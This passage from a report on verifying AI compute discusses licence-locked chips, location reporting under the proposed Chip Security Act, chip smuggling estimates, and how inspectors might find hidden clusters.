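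Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, disconnected chip in an unknown place. The 64 silent chips could fail to respond to such a signal, just as they fail to respond to attestation requests. Under the licence scheme, chips that stayed out of contact would stop working once their allowance ran out.

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

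If every accelerator had a working lock, the authoriser could cap their total use. Suppose it issues enough licences for the work of 1,000 chips. The prover could send the authoriser nonces from the 64 hidden chips instead of from declared ones, since a random number does not identify the chip that produced it. But the licences of 64 declared chips would then run out, so the prover could compute in secret but would have no extra computing power.

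This bound has three weak points:

- **Older chips.** An accelerator made before the lock existed will run for as long as its owner can keep it in repair.
- **Outside production.** A factory that is not in the scheme can simply leave out the lock.
- **Defeated locks.** A prover that overcomes the lock on a chip can use that chip without asking anyone.

The first two are why Baker and colleagues find that locks provide assurance only after someone has found the fabrication plants and perhaps the older clusters. A lock therefore needs much of the same groundwork as the ledger. Once that is done, the lock reduces the need to track every new chip, because a stolen one soon becomes useless.

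Retrofitting could shorten the wait. Scher and Thiergart discuss adding the guarantee processor and its sealed enclosure, described earlier, to existing accelerators. They estimate that one version would take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and install. But an engineer needs physical access to install the enclosure, so somebody has to find the chip first. Replacing the old stock would be expensive. At Baker and colleagues' figure of $30,000 each, 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

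New locked chips would take longer to spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to become sufficiently common. The total is five and a half to eight years.

Petrie's main aim for the locks is to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, chiefly by a well-funded non-state group. Thousands of separate blocks could make each chip slow and costly to unlock. That is a large obstacle for someone with 10,000 chips, but a state that needs only 64 might be willing to pay. Petrie also considers the more ambitious threat from states, including ones that help design and make the chips. Such a state might try to have a batch made without working locks. But an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed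 said that changing an existing chip's design would normally need several approvals, and that many people at the manufacturer would know about it.

Few governments would let a rival switch off their computers. Petrie suggests that using the signing keys could require approval from several parties. Baker and colleagues describe a gentler option in which the prover licenses its own chips, using a small set of authorising chips that the verifier monitors. The verifier could then see every licence but could not refuse any.

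### Chips that report their location

Location reporting is less intrusive and closer to becoming law. Servers in several known places time a chip's replies, as in distance bounding. Together, the times give the chip's rough position, which may be enough to show that a chip sold to a customer in one country has not moved to another.

The method depends on a secret key in the chip. Scher and Thiergart note that H100s have such keys but doubt that the keys are secure enough against the most capable states. They estimate that new chips with better protection, if needed, would add at least two years.

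A chip that doesn't report has no measured location, but a seller with a list of every chip sold could ask the owners of the missing chips about them. Location reporting therefore works best as an addition to that list and, like the list, misses chips that nobody recorded.

The Chip Security Act, which US lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allowed facility inspections, company statements, and location signals from the chips. A company that is hiding chips will leave them out of its statement. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, describes location signals as the hardest of the three methods to evade. It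 adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, also found them the cheapest.

The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November 2026 the bill was in the Senate's version of the annual defence act. In early December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last lawmaker whose consent it needed had agreed to include it in the final package. Congress still had to pass that package, though it has passed one every year for half a century. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

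Eastland reports that NVIDIA will require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which was originally optional, can track where processors are for US government audits. If a neocloud has bought 10,000 chips and reports on 9,936, NVIDIA can compare that with its sales records and ask about the other 64. But a smuggler who obtains chips through someone else has no contract with NVIDIA requiring the software and can leave it off.

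Knowing exactly where a chip is reveals little about who is using it, because a company can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. A separate bill in the same package, the AI Overwatch Act, includes provisions against Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres.

The Chip Security Act would not disable a chip that turned up in the wrong place. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require each advanced processor to have an operating licence and verify it before going online.

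### How many chips have already gone missing?

An estimate of smuggling would help account for the chips the ledger leaves unexplained, but the latest public claim is not a usable estimate. In October 2026, NVIDIA said that authorities and the media had found only an "insignificant" diversion of controlled American products, tiny compared with the computing capacity China already had.

NVIDIA has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Even if the statement is accurate, it covers only detected diversion, which is a lower bound on the total. Smugglers try to avoid detection, so the true number could be close to the detected one or many times larger. A verifier would want to know how many chips NVIDIA had sold to each customer and how many of those the customer could still account for.

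Infobae reports, citing NBC News, that US authorities are conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys from NVIDIA, over alleged smuggling of chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export laws. Whatever the outcome, a sales record would show that the chips had gone to a customer in Singapore but not where they were a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* makes the general point that export controls assume diversion through third countries can be detected, but do not themselves provide a way to detect it.

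### Looking for the remainder

If the parties cannot explain the 2,300 missing chips, inspectors have to look for them. If the production figure is right, they can use the ledger to tell when the search is complete. After finding 2,200 of the chips, for example, they would know that at most 100 are left.

Searching for buildings is harder than searching for chips. Scher and Thiergart think satellites and power records might reliably reveal a site with more than 50,000 AI chips. But a state could split its hardware among smaller sites and train one model across all of them. Their example is 100,000 H100s divided among 20 data centres of 5,000 each. A state that wanted to cheat could easily afford this even if it made training 30% more expensive.

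A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. At the same rate, 64 chips would need about as much as 70 homes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of around 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so a 5,000-chip cluster could also sit inside a known data centre. If efficiency keeps improving by their figure of 1.6 times a year, the same amount of computing as the 6-megawatt site provides will need about 1.5 megawatts in three years.

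People and suppliers offer better leads at this size. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of the firms that sell them and auditing companies' accounts for discrepancies. Hiding a site from one method can also expose it to another. A state could avoid satellites by putting its servers under the sea, but few companies have built an underwater data centre, and any of their employees could reveal the project. Sixty-four chips need far less equipment, money and specialist help, and a prover could probably install them in an ordinary office building with a good electricity supply.

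Missing chips also become more dangerous as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that these methods become about three times as efficient each year. If that continued for two years, 2,300 chips could train a model that would take 20,700 of the same chips today. A number of missing chips that the parties could tolerate when they signed an agreement might therefore be unacceptable by the time inspectors finished looking for them.

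### Is tracking a technical problem or a political one?

Baker and colleagues are fairly hopeful. They propose chain-of-custody checks and licence-locked servers as two separate ways to deal with hidden clusters, supported by whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. They outline plausible answers to every practical difficulty they identified, but expect the technical methods to remain open to evasion until much more research is done. Their threshold of thousands of chips also leaves much more room for error than a search for 64 would.

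In a 2026 online exchange about a network-tap design, a commenter objected that the design needed, at a minimum, chip tracking that both sides trusted, because a government and its companies could together build data centres the verifier knew nothing about. The respondent agreed, calling tracking a very important "upstream problem" outside the scope of the design, and suggested that the solutions were more political than technical.

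Serial numbers, cameras, registers and audits all exist, and Scher and Thiergart think physical tracking is technically possible now. The difficult part is getting permission to use these tools in a rival's factories and data centres. Secure location reporting and licence locks would need less access, but engineers have not finished them.

The history of the Chip Security Act supports the political view. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. If he is right, the main obstacle was not engineering, even though the act involved only one government and companies subject to its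 laws. The act also covers only exported chips, so it would not require the United States to let a rival count the chips it keeps at home.
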